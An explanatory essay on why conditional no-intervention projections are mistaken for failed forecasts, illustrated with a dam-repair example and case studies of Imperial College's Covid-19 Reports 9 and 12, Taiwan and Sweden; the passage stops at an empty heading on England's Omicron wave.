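# No-intervention projections misread as failed predictions

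## What a no-intervention projection claims

A no-intervention projection describes what would happen if nobody responded to a threat. Epidemiologists make such projections early in an outbreak, climate scientists have made them for decades, and people who warn about advanced AI make them too, often without using the term. When people act on the warning and the disaster doesn't happen, some mistakenly conclude that the warning was wrong.

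Suppose an engineer inspects an old dam and tells its owner that it will probably fail within ten years unless someone repairs it. The owner pays for the repair. Ten years later the dam is still standing, and a local reporter writes that the engineer raised a false alarm. The reporter has misread the prediction, which was about what would happen without the repair. The engineer may still have been wrong, because the unrepaired dam might have stood for another century.

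### The terms

The engineer made a projection, which is a statement of what would happen under a given condition, in this case that nobody repairs the dam. A forecast is a statement of what will happen, taking likely responses into account, so to forecast the dam's fate the engineer would also have to guess whether the owner will find the money for repairs. Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* that forecasters also make assumptions, about public behaviour for instance, but include their uncertainty about those assumptions in the forecast. People who make projections state some of their assumptions as conditions, usually without saying how likely those conditions are.

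The IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, gives climate science's standard wording in its 2022 *Glossary*: "Unlike predictions, projections are conditional on assumptions", which may or may not come true. In *Scenarios, schmenarios…*, the climate modeller Gavin Schmidt (2026) explains that climate scientists use conditional projections because emissions depend on developments that are hard to predict decades ahead. Fracking, cheap renewables and the Paris Agreement all changed the course of emissions.

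Demographers distinguish projections from forecasts more sharply. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), a study of world population forecasts, quotes a demographic dictionary that describes projections as "in general purely formal calculations" from assumed rates of birth, death and migration. The dictionary defines a forecast as a projection whose assumptions someone considers realistic. Burch's *Cohort Component Projection* (2018) likens the standard population projection to 2 + 2 = 4, because the output is true given the inputs, though it may not apply to the world. The engineer's projection that the dam will fail if nobody repairs it depends on a theory about old concrete, which can be false. Epidemic and climate projections also depend on theories that can be false, so a projection can be conditional and still be wrong.

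A scenario is a consistent set of assumptions about the future that modellers feed into a model, whether or not they think it likely. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026), which presents the emissions scenarios for the newest round of climate simulations, gives no probabilities for them. Every one of those scenarios also assumes that climate change has no impacts on society, because other researchers will work out the impacts later from the simulations. Runge and colleagues recount that in December 2020 the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which gathers projections from several modelling teams, included a scenario without any vaccination, even though regulators had already approved a vaccine and factories were making it. Nobody expected that scenario to come true, but the Hub wanted it for comparison.

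A no-intervention projection is a baseline scenario, which leaves out the policy under study so that analysts can measure that policy's effect. According to the IPCC, some climate baselines assume no climate policy at all, and others assume the policies already in place or planned. Baselines are also called "business as usual", a looser label that can mean either "no new policy" or "the most likely future", and a listener often can't tell which.

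Specialists don't all use "projection", "scenario" and "forecast" the same way. According to the workshop report *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, Marc Baguelin of Imperial College London reserved "projection" for extrapolations that hold current conditions constant and "scenario" for those in which conditions change. He warned that people often call both "forecasts".

Once the owner has paid for the repair, the engineer's claim becomes a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had people acted differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) gives an example of this change. A speaker warns, "If you go in you will get hurt." The listener stays outside, the roof collapses, and the speaker can now say that if the listener *had* gone in, he *would have* got hurt. People can estimate what would have happened, but they can't observe it. The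 speaker at least has the collapse as evidence, whereas the engineer has none because the repair prevented the event that would have proved the point.

### The two branches

A short formula keeps the projection and the forecast apart. Let D stand for disaster, N for no response and R for a response. P(D|N) is the probability of disaster given that nobody responds. Then

P(D) = P(D|N)P(N) + P(D|R)P(R)

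The left-hand side is the forecast, while the engineer's warning concerns only P(D|N). Suppose the engineer puts P(D|N) at 0.8, gives a repaired dam a 0.05 chance of failing, and thinks there is a 0.1 chance that the owner will do nothing. The forecast is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.08 + 0.045 = 0.125. So the engineer can consistently believe that the dam will very probably fail if nobody repairs it, and that it will very probably survive because the owner is likely to repair it.

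Estimating P(D|N) requires knowledge of concrete and water, while estimating P(N) requires knowledge of the owner, about whom the engineer may know very little. The warning also changes P(N). If the owner had a 0.9 chance of doing nothing before hearing from the engineer, the forecast was then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.725. The warning lowered P(N) to 0.1 and the forecast to 0.125, but P(D|N) remained 0.8.

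Modellers therefore need probabilities for the conditions to turn projections into a forecast that can be scored. In the general method Runge and colleagues describe, modellers cover the full range of uncertainty with a set of scenarios, weight each by how likely it is, and combine the results.

### What a quiet outcome can test

A second engineer, an optimist, might accept all of the first engineer's figures except P(D|N), which the pessimist puts at 0.8 and the optimist at 0.1. Both put the probability that a repaired dam fails at 0.05. The owner repairs the dam and it holds. Both engineers gave that outcome a probability of 0.95, so a bystander who trusted them equally beforehand should trust them equally now. The same would be true if the repaired dam had failed, since both gave that a probability of 0.05.

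Real responses are usually partial or delayed. Suppose the owner does half the repair, and the pessimist would have given a half-repaired dam a 0.4 chance of failing and the optimist 0.07. If the dam holds, that is some evidence for the optimist. Suppose instead that the owner waits four years and then repairs the dam fully. Those four years without repairs test both engineers' claims. If each engineer spreads the risk evenly over the ten years, the pessimist's 0.8 implies about a 15% chance of failure in any year and the optimist's 0.1 implies about 1%, so four years without a failure are nearly twice as probable on the optimist's view.

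| What happens | Probability for the pessimist | Probability for the optimist | Bystander's trust in the optimist, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair, dam fails | 0.80 | 0.10 | 11% |
| No repair, dam holds | 0.20 | 0.90 | 82% |
| Full repair at once, dam holds | 0.95 | 0.95 | 50% |
| Half a repair, dam holds | 0.60 | 0.93 | 61% |
| Four years of inaction, dam holds that long | 0.53 | 0.96 | 65% |

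The last two rows depend on details that people rarely write down beforehand. If the pessimist had said that the danger would come mostly in years eight to ten, four quiet years would be weak evidence against the warning. Few people who warn about doing nothing also publish a figure for doing half of what they recommend, so someone has to work it out afterwards by rescoring with actual inputs, which means rerunning the model with what really happened in place of what its makers assumed.

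The tie in the third row also rests on two simplifications. One is that the owner was equally likely to repair the dam whichever engineer was right. If the owner paid for the repair only after finding fresh cracks, the decision to repair is some evidence for the pessimist. The other is that the engineers agree completely about the repaired dam. In a real model, the projections with and without the intervention usually share parts. An epidemiologist who overestimates how fast a virus spreads will tend to project too many deaths both with and without controls, so the outcome under controls can expose the mistake.

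Howerton and Lessler (2025) argue in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds* that a model's success on one branch is only weak evidence of how well it would do on the other. They show that two models can have the same error under the conditions that occurred and very different errors under the conditions that did not. The two engineers are the extreme case, with identical performance on the repaired dam and a gap of 0.7 on the neglected one.

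One response is to declare the warning void if its condition isn't met. According to Baratgin's *Discovering Early de Finetti Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals*, the probability theorist Bruno de Finetti compared an "if" statement to a bet that is called off unless its condition comes about. The forecasting site Metaculus scores its users this way, as its *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) explains. In the example given there, users put the chance that the value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would drop below $1 trillion at 56% if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached a 5% market share, and at 44% if it did not. If Bing falls short, the site scores the 44% forecast and ignores the 56% one.

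This is a sensible rule for a scoreboard, but "void" leaves the engineer's claim about the concrete unsettled, and that claim was either sound or unsound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example that fits: "If you touch that wire, you will get an electric shock." You leave the wire alone. On one family of theories the remark was still right or wrong, depending on whether the wire was live, and an electrician with a meter could find out. (In textbook logic, by contrast, an "if" statement with a false condition is automatically true. That would make every heeded warning correct, a crank's as much as an engineer's.)

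Someone could check the projection for the dam by drilling cores out of the old concrete or by looking at similar dams that nobody repaired. Howerton and Lessler tested a version of the second approach on simulated outbreaks in 50 places. Their models projected the size of each outbreak at 30% and 50% vaccination coverage, and the simulated coverage in each place fell somewhere in between. Scoring only the projection whose scenario came closest to events gave systematically biased estimates of the models' errors. Using the differences between places to estimate what would have happened at 30% and 50% worked better, recovering the full spread of errors in 10 of 20 comparisons. A related method, which reran each model with the coverage each place reached and extrapolated from its errors, did so in 14 of 20. These are middling results from a simplified simulation with perfect data. Both methods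 also need many places that acted differently, so someone with a single dam would have to rely on the drill cores.

### Two opposite misreadings

The local paper treated a projection as a failed forecast. In the table's terms, it read a repaired dam as a neglected one and became 82% sure that the optimist was right, when the evidence supports only 50%. This misreading often starts well before the outcome is known, when users treat a projection as a forecast. The National Research Council observed that many users of population figures treat the middle projection this way, and Schmidt complains that consultants and banks have used climate projections "as if they were real predictions". Critics have called Imperial College London's projection of 510,000 deaths in Great Britain from an unmitigated Covid-19 epidemic a failed forecast, and have treated the high-emissions climate scenario RCP8.5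 similarly.

The engineer's friends can make the opposite mistake by treating the whole gap between the projection and the outcome as harm averted. They reason that the dam would have flooded the valley and didn't, so the repair saved everyone in it. But this assumes the 0.8 is correct, and if the optimist was right, the repair probably saved nobody.

Howerton and Lessler give an identity that covers both mistakes. The gap between what a model projected under one set of conditions and what people observed under another is the sum of the model's error and the effect of the change in conditions. The model's error is the difference between its projection and what would have happened under the conditions it assumed. Suppose a model projects 100,000 hospital admissions if nobody does anything, but people respond and hospitals admit 20,000. Suppose also that there would have been 60,000 admissions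 without a response, though nobody could observe this. Then half of the 80,000 gap is the model's error and half is the effect of the response. The critic attributes all 80,000 to the model's error and the defender attributes all 80,000 to the response, so each assumes that the other part is zero.

Even the 40,000 may not all be due to government policy. Some of it probably comes from spontaneous behaviour change, the precautions people take without orders, so a defender who credits all of it to policy overcounts a second time.

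The two parts can also have opposite signs. If the same model had projected 30,000 admissions, the gap would be only 10,000 and the projection would look fairly accurate. But the model would have missed half of the admissions that would have occurred without a response, and the response would still have prevented 40,000. The critic and the defender would have little to argue about, and a government that relied on the model next time would expect only half the harm that doing nothing would cause.

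## Imperial College's Report 9 and the 510,000 deaths

On 16 March 2020 a team of epidemiologists at Imperial College London, led by Neil Ferguson, published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon et al., 2020), the ninth in its series of reports on Covid-19. Report 9 includes a projection of about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States in an unmitigated epidemic, in which neither governments nor individuals do anything to slow the spread. A week after the report was published, the British government told people to stay at home, and deaths in Britain stayed far below 510,000.

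The team used the unmitigated epidemic as a baseline for comparing two kinds of policy. Mitigation means slowing the epidemic without stopping it, so that hospitals face a lower peak while immunity builds up. Suppression means cutting contacts until each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, and keeping contacts that low until a vaccine arrives. The British government had been planning for mitigation. Ferguson and colleagues concluded that even under the best mitigation package, about 250,000 people in Britain would die and patients would need eight times as much intensive care as hospitals could supply, and they argued for suppression. They make this case in their summary without mentioning the 510,000 deaths.

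### The arithmetic

The team adapted a simulation it had built years earlier to plan for pandemic influenza. The team placed millions of simulated people across the country to match census data and assigned them to households, schools and workplaces of realistic sizes. When an infectious person meets someone who isn't immune, the virus may pass between them. The team set the odds so that about a third of transmission happens at home, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third elsewhere.

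How far the virus spreads depends mostly on R0, the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune or taking precautions. From the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan, the team chose 2.4, and it also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. With an R0 of 2.4, an epidemic starts to shrink once about 58% of people are immune (1 − 1/2.4), because each case then leads to less than one more. But many people are infectious at that moment, and they go on infecting others. In a population that mixes completely at random, the share that eventually catches the virus, z, satisfies the textbook equation

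z = 1 − e^(−R0 × z)

which gives about 88% when R0 is 2.4. People in the simulation meet the same relatives, classmates and colleagues again and again, so more of their contacts are with people who have already had the virus. That is probably why the simulation's total is lower, at 81%.

The team assumed that 0.9% of infected people would die. It took this infection fatality ratio from Chinese data and adjusted it for Britain's older population. The ratio rises steeply with age, from 0.002% for children under ten to 9.3% for people over 80. Anyone can then check the order of magnitude:

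65 million × 0.81 × 0.009 ≈ 474,000

This is 7% below the published figure. Rounding could account for most of the difference, since a fatality ratio of 0.95% would give 500,000. The same calculation for 330 million Americans gives 2.4 million deaths, slightly more than the published 2.2 million, as expected because the US population is younger.

Ferguson (2023) recalled for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, that a BBC radio interviewer had worked through nearly the same calculation on air on 12 February 2020, with up to 80% of people infected and 1% of those infected dying. Ferguson did not state the answer himself because he feared sounding alarmist. His team later got almost identical results for Britain from a much simpler model. The detailed simulation was useful for comparing measures such as school closures and household quarantine, but the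 estimate of 510,000 deaths hardly depended on it.

The projection of 510,000 deaths depended heavily on the fatality ratio, which had a 95% credible interval of 0.4% to 1.4%. Projected deaths are proportional to this ratio, so the interval implies a range of about 230,000 to 790,000 deaths. Ferguson and colleagues printed the interval in a table of inputs but did not give a corresponding range for the 510,000.

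### The condition

The projection is for the "(unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour". Ferguson and colleagues expected neither part of this condition to hold. The report's introduction calls significant spontaneous change "highly likely" even if governments did nothing. In the notation used for the dam, they projected what would follow from N and said that P(N) was small.

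Yet in the next sentence, Report 9 says "we predict" that 81% of people would catch the virus, and a few lines later "we would predict" about 510,000 deaths. The "would" is correct because it refers to the condition of no intervention, but it is easily lost when someone copies the number. The American Institute for Economic Research complained at the time that news outlets were reporting 510,000 and 2.2 million deaths as predictions, although the team had called that outcome unlikely. The outlets should have kept the condition, but the team could have made that easier by writing "projection" and putting the condition in the same sentence as the deaths.

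The projection also leaves out any extra deaths from an overwhelmed health service, even though the same simulation shows demand for critical care peaking at more than 30 times the supply. Ferguson has since argued that the 510,000 was probably optimistic because the fatality ratio was based on patients getting hospital treatment. The assumption that every patient gets treatment therefore makes the figure too low as a guide to a real epidemic without government action, although the assumption that nobody takes precautions makes it too high.

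### The supposed revision to 20,000

Report 9 also contains a table of projected deaths in Great Britain over two years under three suppression packages. In all three, sick people isolate at home and the whole population practises distancing. The packages differ in whether patients' households quarantine and whether schools and universities close. Distancing and any closures start when the weekly number of new Covid-19 patients in intensive care passes a trigger, which the team varied from 60 to 400, and stop when it falls to a quarter of that trigger. The ranges below cover the different triggers, and acting earlier generally gives the lower figures.

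| R0 | Nothing done | Isolation, quarantine, distancing | Isolation, distancing, closures | All four measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 410,000 | 44,000–47,000 | 6,400–30,000 | 5,600–26,000 |
| 2.2 | 460,000 | 61,000–68,000 | 9,700–39,000 | 6,900–31,000 |
| 2.4 | 510,000 | 85,000–98,000 | 12,000–53,000 | 8,700–39,000 |
| 2.6 | 550,000 | 110,000–120,000 | 20,000–71,000 | 12,000–48,000 |

On 25 March, two days after the lockdown began, Ferguson gave evidence by video to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee. When the chair asked whether he had a projection of deaths, Ferguson answered that the report of 16 March had found that deaths "would probably be unlikely to exceed about 20,000" with what was effectively a lockdown, and could be substantially lower (transcript, *UK science, research and technology capability and influence in global disease outbreaks*, 2020).

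The Washington Times (2020) called this a "startling turnaround" from Ferguson's earlier 500,000. A Washington Examiner headline, quoted by AIER, said that he "revises to 20K or fewer". But the two numbers belong to different columns of a table that he and his colleagues had published nine days earlier. In that table, 18 of the 60 figures for suppression are 20,000 or lower. National Review pointed out at the time that the low estimates came from the original study, and The Washington Times reported on 28 March that Ferguson stood by the 500,000 if nobody took any steps against the epidemic. If anything, the evidence then arriving pointed to a higher figure for doing nothing, because the virus was spreading faster than the team had assumed.

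A better criticism is that the 20,000 figure was an optimistic reading of the table. All 18 of the low figures assume that schools and universities close and that action begins before weekly intensive-care cases pass 200. Ferguson later said that the number had already passed 400 by 22 March. With a trigger of 400, an R0 of 2.4 and all four measures, the table gives 39,000 deaths. Ferguson did, however, tell the MPs that he was not giving them a detailed projection from the latest data.

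Ferguson's forecast of 20,000 deaths under a lockdown soon proved far too low. Thomas (2020), in *Excess registered deaths in England and Wales during the COVID-19 pandemic*, compared registered deaths with the number expected from the trend of the 2010s. By the end of April there were about 45,300 more deaths than expected among people aged 45 and over, and by 22 May there were about 56,600 in all. Because the lockdown did happen, this was a failed forecast in the ordinary sense, unlike the 510,000 figure that critics cited.

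In June, Ferguson told MPs what he thought had gone wrong. According to Imperial College London's *Neil Ferguson talks modelling, lockdown and scientific advice with MPs*, about 1,500 to 2,000 infected people had probably arrived undetected from Italy and Spain in the first two weeks of March. He said border checks were missing about 90% of infections, whereas his team had assumed two-thirds. He had also expected care homes, where about half of the deaths occurred, to be better protected. The London Economic reported his estimate that a lockdown one week earlier would have cut the final death toll by at least half.

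### Two years of deaths in the UK

The table covers two years, so it can be compared with what happened in the UK over two years. Ferguson puts British excess deaths in that period at less than 0.25% of the population, or fewer than about 170,000. A cruder estimate gives a similar answer. In *Third Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023), he says that 75% of the UK's Covid-19 deaths in the first two years came after 1 September 2020. By 22 May 2020, 43,205 death certificates in England and Wales mentioned Covid-19. If that was about a quarter of the two-year total, the total was about 173,000.

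So the toll was higher than any of the suppression figures and less than half of the lowest figure for doing nothing. That comparison shows little, because the UK didn't follow any of the table's scenarios. The table assumes no vaccine, but Britain began vaccinating in December 2020, which pushed deaths below what the table would imply. The table also assumes a single strain with lasting immunity. Britain had the more transmissible Alpha variant from late 2020, then Delta, then Omicron, which often reinfected people, and these variants pushed deaths up.

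Restrictions in England also differed from those in the simulation, where distancing returns as soon as intensive-care cases pass the trigger and, for an R0 of 2.4, is in force 68% to 89% of the time. England had lockdowns in spring 2020, November 2020 and early 2021, with looser and changing rules between them. Ferguson describes the government's approach in autumn 2020 as acting "as incrementally and as late as possible" while keeping hospitals within capacity. Most of the deaths came during and after that autumn, so anyone who blames the model for underestimating them would first have to allow for the delays in imposing restrictions.

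The first wave allows a closer comparison, because British policy did resemble one of the packages for a few weeks. In *How Government Leaders Violated Their Epistemic Duties during the SARS-CoV-2 Crisis*, Winsberg, Brennan and Surprenant (2020) argued that governments had imposed lockdowns on inadequate evidence and, among other things, that Report 9 had exaggerated the demand for intensive care. Van Basshuysen and White (2021) replied in *Were Lockdowns Justified?* by comparing what happened with the closest row of the report's table. Schools closed on 20 March, after a week in which about 300 new Covid-19 patients had entered intensive care. With a trigger of 300, an R0 of 2.4 and all four measures, the projected peak is 4,000 occupied beds. The real peak in April was about 3,900 in England alone, and van Basshuysen and White called the projection "remarkably accurate".

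The match is less impressive than it looks, because the same row gives 34,000 deaths over two years, and England and Wales passed that number before the end of April 2020. A projection that gets the beds right and the deaths badly wrong probably contains errors that cancel, and Ferguson's own list of the report's faults includes some that would do so. The team had assumed that 4.4% of infected people would need hospital treatment, when the real share was closer to 3%, and that intensive-care patients would stay longer than they did. It also hadn't allowed for the many people who died outside hospital, in care homes or at home. These mistakes inflated the projected demand for beds, while the late start of suppression meant far more people caught the virus than the team had assumed.

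Still, the reply is a valid answer to this particular charge. Report 9 didn't predict that suppression would leave intensive care far more crowded than it was, and its errors about deaths under suppression were underestimates.

### Rerunning the model with what happened

A fairer test is to score the model again with actual inputs. Rice, Wynne and colleagues did this in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, published in the BMJ in October 2020. The four researchers, mostly physicists, worked independently of Imperial. Imperial had not released the original code, so they used its input files for Report 9 with CovidSim, a public version that Ferguson's team had rebuilt with Microsoft and GitHub.

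They first repeated the report's mitigation scenarios. The simulation is partly random, so they averaged ten runs of each scenario. Total deaths varied by about 5% from run to run, and the timing of the peak by about five days. Their results essentially matched the published ones. This rules out a fluke or a copying mistake as the source of the numbers, but the rerun would also repeat any false assumptions in the original.

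Rice and colleagues then simulated something close to the real response, with school closures, isolation, quarantine and general distancing from late March. They set the start of the epidemic so that about 15,600 people had died by 9 April, and tried different values of R0. The higher values, probably those between 3.0 and 3.5, fitted the recorded deaths best. They concluded that the model "would have produced a good forecast" if its users had run it with an R0 of about 3.5.

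Calling this a "good forecast" overstates the result, because Rice and colleagues chose the starting point and the R0 after seeing the deaths. They acknowledge that other adjustments might have fitted the data equally well. In their best fit, about 10% of the population caught the virus in the first wave, compared with about 5% in antibody surveys at the time, though the surveys may have missed some infections. They also couldn't check the model's intensive care figures, because NHS England had stopped publishing the data. They did show that the model could reproduce the first wave with believable inputs. Ferguson's team later estimated from hospital data that R0 had been about 2.8 to 3, so its original 2.4 was too low.

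That error affects some columns of the table much more than others. Raising R0 from 2.4 to 2.6 increases deaths by only 8% when nobody does anything, because most people catch the virus either way. It increases them by 23% under all four measures with the latest trigger, and by 38% with the earliest. By the random-mixing equation, even an R0 of 3 would only raise the share infected from 88% to 94%. According to Ferguson, later studies put the fatality ratio in Britain's first wave at about 1%. Both main inputs behind the 510,000 therefore seem to have been slightly low.

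The model's good fit to the first wave is some evidence for the no-intervention projection, but only as evidence about the inputs. It shows how well the model describes an epidemic in a population that has sharply cut its contacts, but nobody has observed the epidemic in Britain without those cuts.

The paper's best-known finding is that total deaths went up when Rice and colleagues added school closures to isolation, quarantine and the shielding of people over 70. Report 9 had the same result in its table of mitigation policies, where, at an R0 of 2.4 and the earliest trigger, adding school and university closures shrinks the reduction in deaths from 49% to 29%. This happens because the simulations assume that the government lifts its measures after about three months and then does nothing about the second wave, which is larger if fewer young people caught the virus in the first. In the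 Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to reanalysis of model used for Imperial Report 9*, the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse pointed out that ministers were bringing restrictions back as the second wave grew, and he warned readers not to take the result as a forecast.

### Could the baseline have happened?

The most serious objection to the 510,000 figure accepts that it was conditional, but disputes the condition that people would not change their behaviour. People who see thousands dying every day stop visiting pubs and hugging their grandparents, whether or not the law tells them to. If the unmitigated epidemic was never a real possibility, comparing a policy with it credits the policy with what people would have done anyway, and makes lockdown look far more beneficial than it was. *Lockdown*, an essay from the Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank, makes this argument about early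 cost-benefit studies in general. It calls them "grossly inaccurate", partly because they took their estimates of benefits from models of this kind.

There is evidence that people changed their behaviour substantially without being ordered to. Full Fact (2020), a British fact-checking charity, quoted an analysis suggesting that infections in England and Wales began to fall before the full lockdown of 23 March. People's own choices might explain some of that fall, and so might measures already in place, such as the request to work from home and the closure of pubs. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Did lockdowns work?*, which pools earlier studies, estimates that the average lockdown in Europe and the United States in spring 2020 reduced Covid-19 deaths by only 10.7%. Other researchers have sharply criticised its methods. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't contradict Report 9, because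 the research compared legal orders with voluntary measures, as The Guardian reported, and not lockdown with doing nothing.

Steven Riley, a colleague of Ferguson's and co-author of Report 9, tried to estimate deaths under a more realistic baseline. He did so in a paper written in early March 2020 that urged the government to contain the virus, and Ferguson's third statement describes its successive drafts. The 1 March draft used an R0 of 2.1 and a fatality ratio of 1%. It projected 464,000 UK deaths with no intervention and 339,000 with what Riley called a "reasonable non-directed response", in which spontaneous behaviour change and some official measures together cut transmission by a quarter. With immediate and successful containment, it projected 148 deaths.

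On those figures, containment saves about 464,000 lives against the first baseline and about 339,000 against the second. The difference is 125,000 lives, or 27% of the larger figure, so using the first baseline greatly exaggerates the benefit if the partial response would have happened anyway. The same policy saves the most lives with either baseline.

Riley's next draft, dated 7 March, projected 531,000 deaths over 18 months in an unmitigated epidemic and 347,000 under a well-managed mitigation policy. But if people cut their contacts of their own accord once hospitals filled up, the projection for the same mitigation policy fell to 82,000 deaths over that period, with very few people immune at the end. Compared with that scenario, suppression, with 2,300 projected deaths, would save about 80,000 lives rather than the more than half a million it would save compared with an unmitigated epidemic.

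Ferguson told Riley that this scenario was highly speculative and worried that he was using a model "as a rhetorical tool", with assumptions picked to favour one policy. In the final version, of 10 March, Riley assumed that the fatality ratio would rise from 1% to as much as 5% where hospitals were overwhelmed, and his estimate of deaths if mitigation failed became 400,000 to 1.7 million. Over ten days, Riley's estimates of deaths in an unsuppressed British epidemic had ranged from 82,000 to 1.7 million. Much of that range came from guesses about how people would behave and how hospitals would cope.

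Ferguson gives the best defence of the plain baseline. He says that his team left out spontaneous behaviour change because nobody had a validated model of it, and that epidemiologists routinely include an epidemic without intervention to measure what intervention achieves. The assumption that nobody reacts is unrealistic but easy to understand, and a reader who thinks people would halve the death toll by changing their behaviour on their own can adjust for that. A baseline that included behaviour change would have looked more realistic, but it would have depended on a made-up number.

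A death toll of that size was also less far-fetched than the assumption behind it. In Bulgaria, which had the world's highest excess mortality in the first two years of the pandemic, about 1% of the population died, by Ferguson's account. The projected 510,000 deaths were just under 0.8% of Great Britain's population. Bulgaria locked down early but, according to Ferguson, had lifted most of its restrictions by autumn 2020, and 0.25% of its people then died within two months. Its deaths came in several waves and from several variants, so it doesn't closely match the simulated epidemic. But it shows that voluntary caution doesn't always keep deaths far below the projected level.

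The objection weakens the 510,000 figure more than it weakens Report 9's advice, because the case for suppression rested on the mitigation scenarios. Those scenarios also leave out spontaneous caution, but they put peak demand for intensive care at eight times the supply. To keep hospitals within capacity, people would have had to voluntarily cut that peak by seven-eighths, on top of following the official measures. By 25 March the NHS had found more beds, and Ferguson told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that the ratio under mitigation would have been about three. Voluntary caution would then have had to cut the peak by two-thirds, which is a large reduction but not obviously impossible.

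The objection is fully correct against anyone who subtracts the UK's actual deaths from 510,000 and calls the difference lives saved by lockdown. That difference, about 340,000, also includes the effects of vaccines, voluntary caution, new variants and the model's own errors. Report 9 also gave no figure for lockdown. Ferguson points out that the word appears only once in the report, that its strictest package was closer to the measures of 16 to 20 March than to the stay-at-home order of 23 March, and that he and his colleagues did not discuss whether the measures would be law or only advice.

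## Covid projections for places that imposed few restrictions

Britain locked down, so nobody could observe the no-intervention epidemic that Report 9 described. Critics of Imperial's projections therefore turned to places that did not lock down. Deaths far below the no-intervention projection in such a place would count against it only if people there had also kept behaving as usual, because the projection assumed no voluntary changes in behaviour as well as no government restrictions.

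### Report 12 and its critics

On 26 March 2020, ten days after Report 9, the Imperial team published Report 12, which covers 202 countries. Walker, Whittaker and colleagues (2020) projected that without interventions 7.0 billion people would catch the virus that year and 40 million would die. A form of mitigation in which older people cut their social contacts by 60% and everyone else by 40% would halve deaths. Suppression would save far more people, especially if it began early. About 1.9 million people would die worldwide if countries acted once weekly deaths reached 0.2 per 100,000 people, and about 10 million if they waited for 1.6 per 100,000. A spreadsheet gave figures for each country. Science Focus reported that the researchers stressed they were not predicting what would happen.

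In 2020 the American Institute for Economic Research complained that news outlets were reporting Report 9's figures as predictions. A year later it treated Report 12's figures as predictions itself. AIER compared them with reported deaths up to 26 March 2021 and concluded that Imperial had failed almost everywhere. In Taiwan, for example, Imperial had projected 179,000 deaths and 12 people had died. AIER calculated that Imperial had overstated deaths by 392% in Sweden, 11,670% in Japan and 17,461% in South Korea.

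AIER described the unmitigated scenario as one "in which governments did nothing at all", but Walker and colleagues also assumed no "spontaneous social distancing". The percentage errors are misleading too, because they grow as a country's response improves. If Taiwan's controls had worked half as well and 24 people had died, the percentage error would have halved, with no change in the projection.

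AIER also checked the mitigation and suppression figures, which is a fairer test because nearly every country took some measures. It found the mitigation figures too high everywhere, by 20% to 30% even in hard-hit countries such as Peru. But at the end of May 2021, Peru's government raised its official toll from about 69,000 to about 180,000. If its earlier counts were too low by the same proportion, the mitigation figure for Peru was only about half the real toll. For suppression, AIER checked only the projections for a late start and found them too high in all but about 20 countries. By the time of AIER's comparison, countries had reported about 2.8 million deaths worldwide, which is between the totals projected for an early and a late start.

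AIER has a stronger case when it objects to Ferguson's team claiming credit for saving millions of lives. Walker and colleagues wrote that early suppression could save 38.7 million people, but that figure includes people whom voluntary caution would have saved anyway.

### Taiwan and Sweden

Taiwan avoided a lockdown in the first year because its government intervened early. Officials began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019. In March 2020 the government closed the border to most foreigners and required arrivals to quarantine for 14 days, which it enforced by tracking their phones and fining those who left. It rationed masks so that everyone could get some, and most people wore them. Contact tracers followed up the few cases that got through.

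Neither part of the condition held, so Taiwan's 12 deaths are almost no evidence of what an uncontrolled epidemic would have done. People who believed the projections and people who doubted them could both have expected so few deaths. In 2022 Taiwan relaxed its controls, Omicron spread widely, and about 14,000 people died even though most of the population was vaccinated. This suggests that the island had no natural protection that would have kept deaths in the dozens.

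Taiwan is evidence against the claim that only a stay-at-home order could prevent mass deaths, but Walker and colleagues didn't make that claim. They listed testing and isolating cases among the measures that could suppress transmission.

Sweden is a harder case, because the virus spread widely there and the government relied mostly on advice. It asked people to work from home if they could, stay at home with any symptoms and avoid unnecessary travel, and asked those over 70 to limit their contacts. It also limited public gatherings to 50 people in March 2020 and to eight that November, and banned visits to care homes from April. Upper secondary schools and universities moved to remote teaching in March. Many Swedes went further than the rules required, and commuting and Easter travel fell sharply.

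Sweden therefore did not meet the no-intervention condition either, though it came closer than Taiwan. AIER's 392% implies a projection of about 66,000 deaths, against roughly 13,400 reported by late March 2021. The mitigation scenario matches Swedish policy more closely. *The impact of COVID-19 and strategies for mitigation and suppression* (Walker, Whittaker and colleagues, 2020), the journal version of Report 12, estimated that mitigation with extra distancing for older people would cut deaths in a typical high-income country by 60%. Applying that reduction to the Swedish projection gives about 26,000 deaths, still about twice the reported number.

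Some of that remaining gap exists because Sweden's epidemic did not follow the mitigation scenario. In that scenario, infections rise to a single peak and then decline because enough people are immune. In Sweden, infections fell in the summer of 2020 while most people were still susceptible, and rose again in the autumn, before vaccination began at the end of December. Swedes therefore achieved suppression for some months, mostly without legal orders.

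An estimate of how deadly the virus was in Sweden offers a more direct check. In June 2020 the country's Public Health Agency estimated that about 0.6% of infected people in Stockholm had died, with a range of 0.4% to 1.1%. If 81% of Sweden's 10.3 million people had caught the virus, as Report 9 assumed for Britain, then

10.3 million × 0.81 × 0.006 ≈ 50,000

The range is about 33,000 to 92,000, so the implied projection of 66,000 may have been somewhat high, but not by a factor of nearly five. Most of the 392% probably reflects what Swedes did and the arrival of vaccines. The 66,000 figure would have been badly wrong as a forecast for a country without a lockdown, and a politician who used it to predict the effect of voluntary measures deserved the criticism.

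### England's Omicron wave

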